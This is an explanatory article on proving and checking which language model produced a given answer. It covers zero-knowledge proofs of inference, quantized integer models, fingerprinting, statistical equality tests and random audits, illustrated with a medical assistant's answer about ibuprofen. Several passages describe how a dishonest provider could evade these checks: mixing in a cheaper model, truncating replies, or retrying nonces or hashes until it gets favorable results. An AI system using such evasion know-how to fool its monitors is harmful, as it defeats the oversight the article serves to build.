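
Solberg and Song both build theirs from an error-correcting code. The provider stretches the weights into a longer list, in which even a small change to the weights alters most of the entries. For the weights 6 and 8, the list could hold the values of 6 + 2t from t = 0 to t = 7:

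6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20

If 7 replaces 6, the line becomes 7 + t and the list becomes 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, which matches the original only in the second position. The provider hashes the list into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.

In a real system, the random t is almost never one of the listed positions, so the provider must show that its claimed value and the list belong to the same polynomial. It repeatedly combines the list into one half as long, committing to shorter versions along the way, until only a few numbers remain. The reader's software then opens random positions to check that the provider combined the numbers correctly. Solberg's list is twice as long as the data, and the software opens 153 positions.

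The model's certifier must therefore sign this root. If the certificate contains an ordinary file digest, someone must also show that the digest and the root refer to the same weights. Solberg adds a digest of everything else that defines the computation, such as rounding rules and tables, and warns that readers must never get this digest from the server, because a server that chose its own tables could prove a different computation.

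### Lookup tables for everything else

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but a language model also uses other functions. Softmax, for example, applies an exponential to the scores that determine how much earlier words influence each word. Solberg computes a table of permitted inputs and their rounded outputs in advance. For the exponential, the table covers 8,388,608 possible inputs. The provider then proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

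It doesn't have to search the table separately for each pair. Suppose a table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the computation used 2, 2 and 5. The provider commits to how often it used each entry, here 0, 2 and 1 times. The software then draws a random Z and checks that

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5)

If the computation had used 3 instead of 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 3), and counts fixed in advance could match that only at a few values of Z. For a table of input-output pairs, the software first uses a random multiplier to combine each pair into one number.

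Lookups also enforce rounding. To prove that 37 divided by 8 rounds to 5, the provider uses a lookup to show that 37 + 4 − 8 × 5, which equals 1, lies between 0 and 7. The false answer 4 would give 9, which is outside the range.

Because the check works with remainders, it misses a forbidden value that appears exactly p times. The value's fractions add up to a multiple of p, which counts as zero. In Solberg's system, a proof for a text of 16,384 tokens involves more than 300p lookups, so Solberg splits them into groups of fewer than p, each with its own counts.

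### How a later reader can check the proof

So far, the reader's software has chosen the random numbers during its exchange with the provider. Someone who finds the blood pressure post later took no part in that exchange, and a recording of it wouldn't convince her, because the provider and the first reader could have agreed on the numbers beforehand and prepared false answers to fit them.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the conversation with a hash function. Whenever the protocol requires a random number, the provider hashes the statement and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result. In the sumcheck example, it would hash the claim of 22 and the polynomial g to obtain t. Changing g afterwards would change t unpredictably. The later reader's software recomputes each hash and performs the same checks, so the proof is transferable evidence. She needs the request, the response,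 the nonce, the sampling settings, the proof and a trustworthy copy of the commitment.

A provider working alone can keep altering its messages until the hash gives favorable numbers, so the chance of success on each attempt must be far smaller than in a live exchange with a verifier.

### What zero-knowledge adds

The proof in the example reveals something about the weights. At t = 3, the reader learns that b(3) = 12. If another proof uses t = 5, she also learns that b(5) = 16 and can draw the line through both points to read off the weights 6 and 8. Solberg's proofs leak information in the same way, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to recover every weight. Solberg intends the current system for models whose weights are already public.

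A zero-knowledge proof prevents this leak. A proof is zero-knowledge if a program with only the public information could produce something that looks just like it, which means the proof can't contain anything useful about the secrets. ZKProof (2020) notes that sumcheck alone lacks this property and that researchers obtained it by combining sumcheck with cryptographic commitments. For example, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves GPT-2's responses without revealing its parameters.

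The provider can hide most of its messages by adding fresh random numbers to them. The stretched list of weights is harder to protect because it stays the same from one proof to the next, and every opened position reveals a little more of it. Song keeps the opened entries secret and shows the reader only a proof that they match the published commitment and pass the checks. Song lists the zero-knowledge argument for the newest, faster version of this prover as unfinished.

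A failed proof can also leak information. If success depends on hidden numbers inside the model, a client can learn about those numbers by noting which requests fail, so Song treats the failure rate as part of the secrecy problem.

In these designs, zero-knowledge protects only the provider's secrets. The patient's question about ibuprofen is part of the public statement, and anyone who checks the proof needs to see it.

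### From one layer to the whole model

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The table shows how Solberg's proof covers the main steps.

| Step in the layer | How the proof covers it |
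|---|---|
| Normalize each token's numbers | Sumcheck for the sum of squares; lookup for the inverse square root |
| Compute queries, keys and values | Sumcheck against the committed weights; lookups for rounding |
| Score each token against earlier ones | Sumcheck |
| Apply softmax to the scores | Lookup in the exponential table |
| Average the values using the softmax results | Sumcheck; lookup for the division |
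| Run the feed-forward network | Sumchecks against the weights; lookup for its non-linear function |

Softmax also needs the largest score for each token, because it subtracts that score from the others to keep the numbers manageable. The provider names the earlier token with the largest score. The exponential table covers only scores at or below the named one, so the lookup for any higher score would fail. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two tools, sumcheck and lookups, to cover every operation in GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

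A proof must also show that each layer's input is the previous layer's output. Otherwise, the provider could choose a convenient input for each layer and still compute every layer correctly. Solberg's proof works backwards from a claim about the scores for the next token. Sumcheck reduces this to a claim about the last layer's output, then to one about its input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the reduction continues back to the table that turns the request's tokens into numbers. *NanoZK* (2026) instead gives each layer its own proof, which includes digests of the layer's input and output. The reader's software checks that each output digest matches the next layer's input digest.

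### From one token to the whole reply

The proof doesn't have to repeat the whole computation for each token the model generates. Each token depends only on the ones before it, so a single pass over the request and the finished reply gives the scores at every position. The provider then proves that it chose each token from those scores by the agreed rule.

At temperature zero, the proof compares the chosen token with every other token in the vocabulary to show that none has a higher score. At higher temperatures, the proof also has to cover a random draw. Suppose that, at some point in the answer about ibuprofen, the model gives "yes" 5 chances in 10, "no" 3 and "ask" 2. The numbers 0 to 4 then stand for "yes", 5 to 7 for "no", and 8 and 9 for "ask". A random fraction of 0.64, multiplied by 10 and rounded down, gives 6, so the token must be "no", and the proof would fail if the provider wrote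 "yes".

The random fractions come from the seed r, which Solberg derives partly from the client's nonce so that the provider can't choose it. Hashing r together with a token's position gives the fraction for that position. Everything that goes into r is public, so a later reader's software can recompute every fraction. Recomputing them doesn't reveal whether the provider posed as the client and tried nonces until one gave a reply it liked.

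Song's sampling also uses a secret key, which the provider commits to in advance, and a second nonce from the server. The server's nonce stops clients from reusing their own nonces to probe the model's raw scores. The tradeoff is that a provider could try several server nonces and keep the reply it prefers.

The provider could also produce every token correctly but stop too soon. For example, it could cut off "You can take ibuprofen with lisinopril only if your doctor agrees" after "lisinopril". Without a stopping rule, any beginning of a valid reply would also count as valid, so Solberg includes the rule in the relation. No token before the last may be a stop token, and the last must either be a stop token or bring the reply to its maximum length.

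Song allows an empty reply in only three cases: the length limit leaves no room for a token, the client cancels before the first token, or the provider's public policy code indicates that an outside filter blocked the request. The proof doesn't show that the block was justified.

### A hidden system prompt

To check the proof, Solberg's reader must have every token that went into the model. If the provider puts a secret system prompt before the question, her software rejects the proof because the proof covers a different input. Most commercial assistants have such a prompt.

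Song's design makes the prompt part of the witness. Let k again be the commitment to the prompt p with salt s, and let T be the chat template. The relation becomes:

*There exist W, p and s such that W matches w, k = H(s ‖ p), and y = F(W, T(p, x), r).*

As before, F is the model's computation, with the rest of the configuration fixed. The reader learns that the committed prompt was used to produce the answer, but not the prompt's text. Song also pads the prompt to a fixed length so that the proof doesn't reveal its length. If the provider changes the prompt, it makes a new commitment to the prompt and keeps the existing one for the weights.

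Hidden reasoning works similarly. The reasoning tokens stay secret, but they are part of the same sequence as the visible reply and follow the same sampling rule. Tool results can also be part of the witness, although the proof doesn't show that they are true.

In a longer conversation, each reply in Song's system comes with a commitment to the conversation so far, including the hidden parts. The next proof has to start from that commitment. If the patient mentioned kidney disease in her first message, the provider can't drop it from the history later without failing the check. The client has to keep the latest commitment, or the provider could return to an earlier point in the conversation unnoticed.

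### What the soundness error means

The soundness error is the chance that the software accepts a proof of a false statement. An error of 2 to the power −100 is about one in 10 to the power 30, the same as the chance of getting heads on 100 fair coin tosses in a row.

Solberg reports an error of 2 to the power −103.4, which combines a cheating provider's chance of success per attempt with the computing work each attempt requires. The 153 opened positions alone leave the provider a chance of about 2 to the power −73.4 per attempt. The provider must also solve a small computing puzzle, which takes about a billion hashes (2 to the power 30), before it learns which positions it must open. A provider that computed 2 to the power 70 hashes, roughly a thousand billion billion, would have about one chance in 11 billion of getting a false proof accepted.

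For a complete proof like Solberg's, a statement is false if even one token differs from the model's output. Designs that check only a sample of the work can have an equally small error for a weaker statement. In both cases, the error figure does not measure how often the model is right about ibuprofen. It also does not measure how much computing the provider did, because a provider with secret weights might choose ones that make a large model trivial to run.

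The figure also holds only if the list of checks is complete. While developing the system, Solberg found a rounding step that could accept false values and added a check for it. The error calculation covers only the random tests, so it would have given the same figure without that check. Solberg's guarantee also assumes that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm this for public weights, but secret weights would need an additional proof that Solberg hasn't built.

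Software can introduce other faults. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems didn't always include the public claims in the hash before generating the random numbers. An attacker could exploit this mistake to get proofs of mathematically impossible statements accepted.

The security argument for Fiat–Shamir also assumes that the hash function's output is perfectly random, which no real hash function achieves. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows an attack on a widely studied protocol based on GKR, a method that applies sumcheck layer by layer. For any choice of hash function, an attacker can rewrite a computation so that it still gives the same results but the verifier accepts a proof of a false output. The attacker must control how the computation is written, which is another reason not to accept the computation's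 description from the provider.

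## What do proofs of inference cost, and which computation do they prove?

In 2024, the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Gong and colleagues. A year later, the zkGPT system of Qu and colleagues took 22 to 25 seconds for GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller.

Neither zkGPT nor zkLLM would have covered all of CareLine's answer about ibuprofen. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and say that zkLLM concentrated on particular components such as softmax. Their system, DeepProve, covers every token the model generates. The table compares it with Solberg's Sable and with FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's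 Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The FlashProve figures come from that article and from Solberg, who compares FlashProve with Sable.

| | DeepProve | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters |
| Hardware | One machine | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
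| Tokens covered | Every generated token | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, with one new token checked in each | 4,096 tokens, including the whole reply |
| Proving time | About 0.7 seconds per token | 223 seconds for all 24 | 92.5 seconds |
| Proof size | — | 18.8 MB per request | 134.8 MiB (141 MB) |
| Checking time | 1 to 3.7 seconds | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 on one | 18.8 seconds on one CPU core |
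| Sampling proved? | No, only the most probable token | No, only the most probable token | Yes |
| Weights hidden? | Described as zero-knowledge | Yes | No |

DeepProve can also divide the work among several machines, which raises its speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

FlashProve can handle such a large model on one GPU because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts. Each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks and so uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters. The prover works only on those parameters and loads them one layer at a time, although it still needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory. The saving is smaller in Sable. Solberg tested a mixture of experts that uses about a tenth of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, and a proof still took 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8 seconds for a model of similar size that uses all its parameters.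 Attention and the commitment to the weights take about the same amount of work however few experts a token uses.

FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and Sable needed new components before it could prove inference for a second family of models. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this kind of effort by building proofs from reusable operators that fit different architectures.

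The company Attestable reports a faster rate, 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but this claim is harder to assess because the company has not published its code. The comparison is Anthropic's, as relayed in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable itself labels its benchmarks alpha results.

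### Two figures for the same prover

Solberg gives FlashProve's speed as about 111 tokens per second. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different way of checking a server's work, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token. Both figures could be correct, even though both are for Llama 4 Maverick on an H100.

The higher speed, about 110 tokens per second, comes from proving a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each (24,576 in total) in 223 seconds. Nearly all of these are tokens that the model read. Under FlashProve's default policy, each proof checks only the next token, so the batch produces 24 checked tokens, or one every 9.3 seconds. The 58.8-second figure appears to be for a request proved by itself, which can't share work with others. Solberg measured the effect of sharing in Sable, where four texts take only 2.7 times as long as one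 because the prover handles the weights and lookup tables once for all four.

A proof of one token is little use to the reader of the blood pressure post. To cover a 300-token answer under the default policy, the provider would need to make 300 proofs, totaling about 5.6 GB. FlashProve therefore has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply in a single proof. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic measured no difference in speed. But this policy supports a weaker claim, because it also accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice.

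Solberg adds that FlashProve has no stopping rule, so a reply that the provider cut short would still pass.

Sable's 92.5 seconds covers the whole reply and its stopping rule. The reply was only 16 tokens long, after a prompt of about 4,080, but Solberg says the division between prompt and reply hardly affects the time. Random sampling at temperature 1 added only 0.08 MiB to the proof, and any change in proving time was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

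### The price of one answer

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, based on a public GPU rental price of $2.50 an hour. Proving four texts of that length together reduces the cost to 4.4 cents each. Longer conversations cost more per token because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A single text of 16,384 tokens took 397.5 seconds and cost 28 cents, while four texts with the same total length took 253.1 seconds. The GPU ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, and a detailed system prompt could use up most of them before the patient asks anything.

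Proving time is also often expressed as a multiple of inference time, but the multiple depends heavily on the comparison. Solberg's figure of 41 to 50 compares Sable with a serving program written for the same project. Sable's proof takes about 90 times as long as inference with SGLang, a widely used serving program. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's proofs used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, another common program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

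All of these tests consisted mostly of reading long prompts, which GPUs do faster than writing responses. Sable's serving program needs about 20 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and write 512 for a single user. At Solberg's measured rate, a proof of all 4,608 tokens would take about 104 seconds, so the user would wait roughly five times as long for the proof as for the answer. When the program serves 32 users at once, each answer takes only about 2.4 seconds of GPU time, so the provider would need more than 40 times as much GPU time for the proof as for the answer.

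Gong and colleagues explain that a provider can return the answer immediately and make the proof later by rerunning the computation. The member of the group could wait to ask for a proof until he decided to post the answer, so the provider wouldn't have to prove answers that nobody shares. The provider would have to keep the request, the nonce and the reply until he asked.

The main obstacle for the later reader is the size of the proof. With FlashProve, she downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and 18.8 MB for each answer, which an ordinary laptop can manage. Sable's proof is larger than most forums would accept as an attachment, and Solberg describes it as suited to an auditor. The group's website could check a proof once and display the result, but then its members would have to trust the website.

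zkLLM's proofs are much smaller, at about 200 KB according to Gong and colleagues, but by Solberg's calculation zkLLM took 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, partly because it ran on an older GPU. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs by generating a second, shorter proof that the checking program accepted the first, so that a reader would need only the second. By an early estimate, the first layer of this compression would take about 10% as much computation as the main proof, but most of the compression has not been built yet.

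### A proof about a different version of the model

Proofs work with whole numbers, while language models normally calculate in floating point, where the order of additions can change the result. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model. For Sable, a conversion program turns the published weights into 8-bit integers, and fixed tables and rounding rules give each input exactly one correct output.

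The integer version is a slightly different model from the original Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg compared it with the original and with two common 8-bit versions, FP8 and SmoothQuant INT8. The comparison measured how often each version's most probable next token matched the original's on a set of Wikipedia articles. It also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, and scores on two tests: MMLU, the knowledge test mentioned earlier, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

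| Version | Same top token as the original | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | — | 5.151 | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 95.5% | 5.186 | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| SmoothQuant INT8 | 93.9% | 5.231 | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 5.580 | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The integer version lost little on the two task benchmarks, but its perplexity was 8.3% higher than the original's and its top token differed at about one position in seven. If each token independently had an 86.3% chance of matching the original's, only about 5% of 20-token passages would match throughout. This is a rough estimate because real text has many predictable stretches.

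Anthropic's tests had similar results. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model had different top tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Ticong reports that Anthropic also compared 192 replies written by ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's choices. None matched at every position, so a strict proof would have failed for every reply, even though nobody had substituted another model.

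A provider therefore can't serve CareLine in the usual way and prove selected answers afterwards. It has to use the integer version for every answer it might later need to prove, which can slow serving. Solberg's serving program was slightly faster than FP8 for a single user, but with 32 users it generated tokens at 79% of the FP8 rate and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

The alternative is to accept replies close to the integer model's choices, as FlashProve's optional policy does. An honest provider could then keep its usual software, but a looser test also makes cheating easier for a dishonest one. If the model scores "yes" and "no" almost equally after a question about two medicines, the test may accept either answer.

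Better integer versions could narrow the gap, though some improvements would make proofs slower. Solberg traced a little over a third of the perplexity increase to the queries and keys, the numbers that attention uses to compare tokens. Storing them in 12 bits instead of 8 would remove that part of the increase but, by Solberg's estimate, would lengthen proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. Dividing the available precision differently between queries and keys removed 23% of the perplexity increase in one newer Qwen3 model and 53% in another, without adding proving time.

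### Whether the original's certificate still applies

A certificate for the original CareLine does not cover the integer version, as with any quantized model. Their close scores don't justify an exception, because two models with similar scores can still answer many questions differently.

In Solberg's results for Qwen3-32B, the integer version scored 1.7 percentage points below the original on GSM8K. It failed 54 problems that the original solved and solved 31 that the original failed, so 85 of the 1,319 results changed, for a net loss of 23. A certifier who recorded only the two scores wouldn't know which answers had changed, and the answer about ibuprofen could be among them.

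The integer version also reasoned aloud at the start of more answers, 527 of 1,319 compared with 92 for the original. For CareLine, a long preamble could use up the token limit before the model reached its warning. Solberg had prompted the model without its chat template, so the effect may be smaller in a real assistant. The ordinary INT8 version began 324 answers this way, so the effect is not specific to proofs.

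The certifier should therefore test the integer version itself and sign the commitment to it. If the model's weights are public, anyone can repeat Solberg's conversion to confirm which original the integer version came from, but this check can't replace the tests.

Unlike the original, Sable's integer model has no defined output if an intermediate number leaves its permitted range, so an honest server then has to refuse the request. Solberg tested for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause them, and found none. Someone who knows the weights might still be able to construct one. If the weights are public, a client who gets a refusal can run the model to check whether it was justified; otherwise the certifier would have to check.

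### Private weights need an inspector

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues showed that a valid proof over private weights does not establish how large or capable the model is. The proof only ties the answer to the weights the provider committed to, so learning more about those weights requires a certifier who has inspected them.

For CareLine, the provider would give the certifier the integer weights and any random values used to hide them in the commitment. The certifier would recompute the commitment, test the model on medical questions, and sign the commitment together with the results. It could also check directly that every weight lies in the range that Solberg's soundness guarantee assumes. Each later proof would tie an answer to weights that an outside party had examined. The reader would also learn more from the test results than from a parameter count, because a large model can still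 give dangerous advice about ibuprofen.

If a provider does not want to hand its weights to anyone, the certifier could run the tests inside a TEE, as in the audits described earlier, and have the same software compute the commitment. The reader would then rely on secure hardware for the certification, but not for every later answer. The certifier could also keep the machine on its own premises to prevent the provider from tampering with it, but the provider would then have to worry about the certifier extracting its weights.

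A commitment that hides the weights can be used for only a limited number of requests. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to make one, which covers roughly 16 million requests. If CareLine proved a million answers a day, it would need a new commitment about every 16 days. The new value would presumably differ from the old one even if the weights were the same, so the certifier would have to sign it or confirm that both values commit to the same weights. Sable's commitment works for any number of proofs because it isn't designed to hide the weights.

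According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could leak information about the model's weights, and it left that risk out of scope for this version. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, which some companies treat as confidential.

### Anthropic's provable-inference prototype

Before releasing FlashProve, Anthropic had publicly committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference". *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, quotes the commitment and describes a technique for signing model outputs so that they are "attributable to a specific set of model weights". According to the summary, auditors could check that the model in service is the one they evaluated, and the technique would also benefit developers who worry about insiders tampering with a deployed model.

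FlashProve presents a working prototype of that kind, though Anthropic tested it on Meta's model, not on Claude. The prototype can keep weights secret, but the test used a 4-bit version that a third party had already published, so the system has not yet protected any secret weights.

Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the protocol is sound and hides the information it is meant to hide. The release includes a slow verifier, which the soundness result covers, and a fast C++ verifier, which it doesn't. The two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match. Somebody still has to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs is not formally verified, but a bug there is less serious for the reader because a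 sound verifier would reject a false proof whatever software produced it.

Wider use would require each laboratory to publish a fingerprint of every model it releases, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which cites TechCrunch. Infobae reports that one use Anthropic suggests is helping regulators, if they require companies to serve only approved models. Claude users can't get these proofs with their answers today, and UA.News reports no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory. Ticong says FlashProve is labeled an unmaintained research artifact in its public repository.

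## What can cheaper checks establish?

A full proof takes dozens of times as much computing as the answer it covers, so researchers also work on checks that use less computing but prove less. These checks differ mainly in what the checker must have. Some require only an account with the service, some require a copy of the weights, and others require a commitment the provider made before it knew what anyone would check.

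### Testing a service from outside

Anyone with an account can test CareLine by sending it questions and studying the replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several such tests on a simulated provider that advertises one open model and secretly serves a cheaper version.

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. The models usually named their family and developer, but correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt saying "You are LLaMA" made models from other families much less reliable at naming themselves.

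In earlier work, classifiers trained on samples of each model's writing told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained a classifier to separate an original model's replies from those of its 8-bit version, it was right between 49% and 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Benchmark scores were no more helpful. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher. A provider can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

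Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a more general test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, and computes

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are two answers from the service, k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token, and E is the average. If both sides run the same model with the same settings, D differs from zero only by chance.

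Suppose the trusted copy begins its answer about ibuprofen with "Avoid" 80% of the time and "Ask" 20% of the time, while the service uses each word half the time. If we compare only the first word, two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.68. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, as do one from each. D is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

To check whether a measured D could be due to chance, the tester randomly shuffles the answers between the two sets and computes D again. Cai and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each test and reported a difference if fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a D as large as the real one. At that threshold, about one honest service in twenty would fail the test.

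For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the test detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, and usually about as often as it would flag an honest service. It worked better on two models with 70 billion parameters, but the detection rate fell to about 5% when the simulated provider mixed its replies so that only 20% came from the 8-bit version. Mixing reduces detection so sharply because D shrinks with the square of the substituted share. In the example, sending one request in five to the substitute would reduce D from 0.18 to 0.0072.

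A difference doesn't prove that the provider cheated, either. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most probable token. The outputs never matched exactly, which they attribute to GPU rounding and differences in the services' software. They also note that D can be large between two copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider. An audit that counts services that "differ" from a published model may therefore include honest ones.

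Some services also return log probabilities, which show how probable each token was under the model. They reveal much more than the text does, and Cai and colleagues call checking them the strongest software method, though still not accurate enough. Log probabilities vary somewhat with the hardware and software, and a provider can withhold them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most probable tokens and Anthropic returned none.

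Cai and colleagues concluded that secure hardware was the most robust solution. On an H100, it reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. They wrote in April 2025, before that autumn's attacks on server memory.

The equality test and the log-probability comparison also need something to compare with, and for a closed model like CareLine, the certifier would have to collect reference answers during its examination. Even with those answers, the reader of the blood pressure post would learn from a successful test only how the service behaved on average that week, and nothing about the paragraph in front of her.

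### Rerunning the model on the finished text

A checker with a copy of the weights can compare the computation itself. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact fingerprint for this purpose, meant for companies that host open models.

1. As the model writes, the provider's software reads the last hidden state, the numbers from which the model computes its scores for the next token. For every 32 new tokens, it picks out the 128 largest values and their positions.
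2. It finds a polynomial that passes through those 128 points and stores the coefficients. For two points, with the value 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5, the polynomial is 2x + 1, so the two numbers 2 and 1 replace four.
3. The checker runs the same model over the question and the finished reply. This can be up to 100 times faster than writing the reply, because the GPU can process all the tokens at once.
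4. The checker finds the 128 largest values in its own run, works out the provider's values from the polynomial, and compares them.

The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for 32 tokens. Storing the complete hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B would take 262 kilobytes.

The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least, and the comparison tolerates some differences. Computers store a floating-point number as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. In the published algorithm, a reply fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents disagree, the mantissas differ by more than 10 units on average, or their median difference is more than 8. In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents disagreed, and the mantissas' average and median differences were at most 6.3 and 4.

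Ong and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 prompts with four models. The check accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from a wrong one. It also detected three hidden system prompts, including an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health, and it detected 16-bit inference presented as 32-bit. However, the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was small, and the tests did not cover compressing the model's stored results for earlier tokens, which also saves memory.

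A more serious gap is that a provider can have a small model write the reply, then run the advertised model over the finished text once to make the fingerprint. Ong and colleagues accept that TOPLOC can't detect this. The advertised model would have processed the whole answer about ibuprofen without generating any of it. Anyone with the open weights could also make a valid fingerprint for a paragraph they had written themselves, so a later reader can't use the fingerprint to determine who wrote the post.

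To close this gap, the checker has to examine how the provider chose each token. Song, whose FlashProve-Next system is compared later, describes two other methods that work with a copy of the model. In DiFR (2025), the provider and the checker use the same random seed, so the checker can work out which token should have come next. The checker can instead compare a condensed version of the model's internal numbers. Given one honest run and one 4-bit run, DiFR gave the 4-bit run the higher suspicion rating over 99.9% of the time.

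SVIP (2024) trains a small separate model to check whether the internal numbers that the provider returns fit the question. Song reports that it misses fewer than 5% of model substitutions and wrongly flags fewer than 3% of runs that used the correct model. Ong and colleagues object that SVIP depends on a trusted third party to retrain the small model, and on a secret that a provider might obtain by signing up as a client.

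Clients of a closed model can't do any of this. Song points out that the checker needs the weights, the full context (including any hidden system prompt) and, for some methods, the sampling seed. CareLine's certifier could hold all of these and rerun disputed answers, but the reader would then have to trust the certifier's report of the result.

### Committing first, with audits at random

A provider that can't predict which replies someone will check has a reason to be honest about all of them. Ong and colleagues sketch a network in which one company answers questions and attaches a fingerprint to each reply, while another checks a random sample. The network rewards valid work and penalizes invalid work.

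The same approach works with proofs. The provider sends a commitment with every reply, an auditor picks some replies at random, and the provider has to prove that the certified model produced them. The provider must commit before the auditor picks, because a provider that knew which replies would be checked could run the certified model for those alone.

Suppose an auditor checks 1% of CareLine's answers. A provider that cheats once has a 99% chance of going undetected. If it cheats 300 times, the chance that the auditor misses every case is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For cheating to lose money on average, the penalty has to be more than 100 times what the provider saves on one answer. Audits are therefore a much stronger deterrent to a provider that wants to use a cheaper model for thousands of patients than to one that wants to alter a single reply.

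Song relies on this reasoning to make FlashProve-Next practical. In one test, the prototype took about 103 times as long to prove a reply as the model took to generate it, so proving 1% of replies would roughly double the provider's computing.

Other schemes rerun the model instead of producing a proof. Song describes several in which the checkers hold the model and put up money that they lose if they cheat. In another, called Verde, several companies run the same request and a referee settles any disagreement. This works as long as at least one of the companies is honest. Verde needs arithmetic that gives identical results on every machine, which slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

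The post about ibuprofen would most likely be among the 99% of answers without a proof. The client could still ask for a proof later, but if the company said it had lost its records of the computation, the reader would have reason to be suspicious but no evidence of what went wrong.

### Proofs that check a sample

A proof can also sample the computation behind a single reply, as in FlashProve-Next, a November 2026 preprint by independent researcher Song. Despite its name, it is not a version of Anthropic's FlashProve.

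The provider serves the model in ordinary floating point while its software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. After the reply, the provider commits to this record, and a hash that covers the commitment determines which pieces the provider must prove. For each piece, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output differs by no more than rounding could cause. Every check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

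As a result, the provider doesn't need an integer version of the model. It commits to the weights it serves, and a certificate for the original CareLine would still apply. But the numerical settings must also match. PyTorch, a widely used program for running models, rounds some partial sums more coarsely by default. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 honest results in one test fell outside the permitted range. More precise settings reduced throughput by 1% to 3%.

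The number of samples follows from simple arithmetic. If half of the computation is wrong, one random sample misses the wrong half with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2 to the power −105. The provider can change a random value in its commitment and try again whenever the hash picks pieces it can't prove. Song allows for 2 to the power 64 attempts, about 18 billion billion. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

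2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about one in two trillion. Song's limit for all errors together is twice that, which leaves the other half for faults elsewhere in the proof. With only 104 samples, the sampling would use up the whole allowance.

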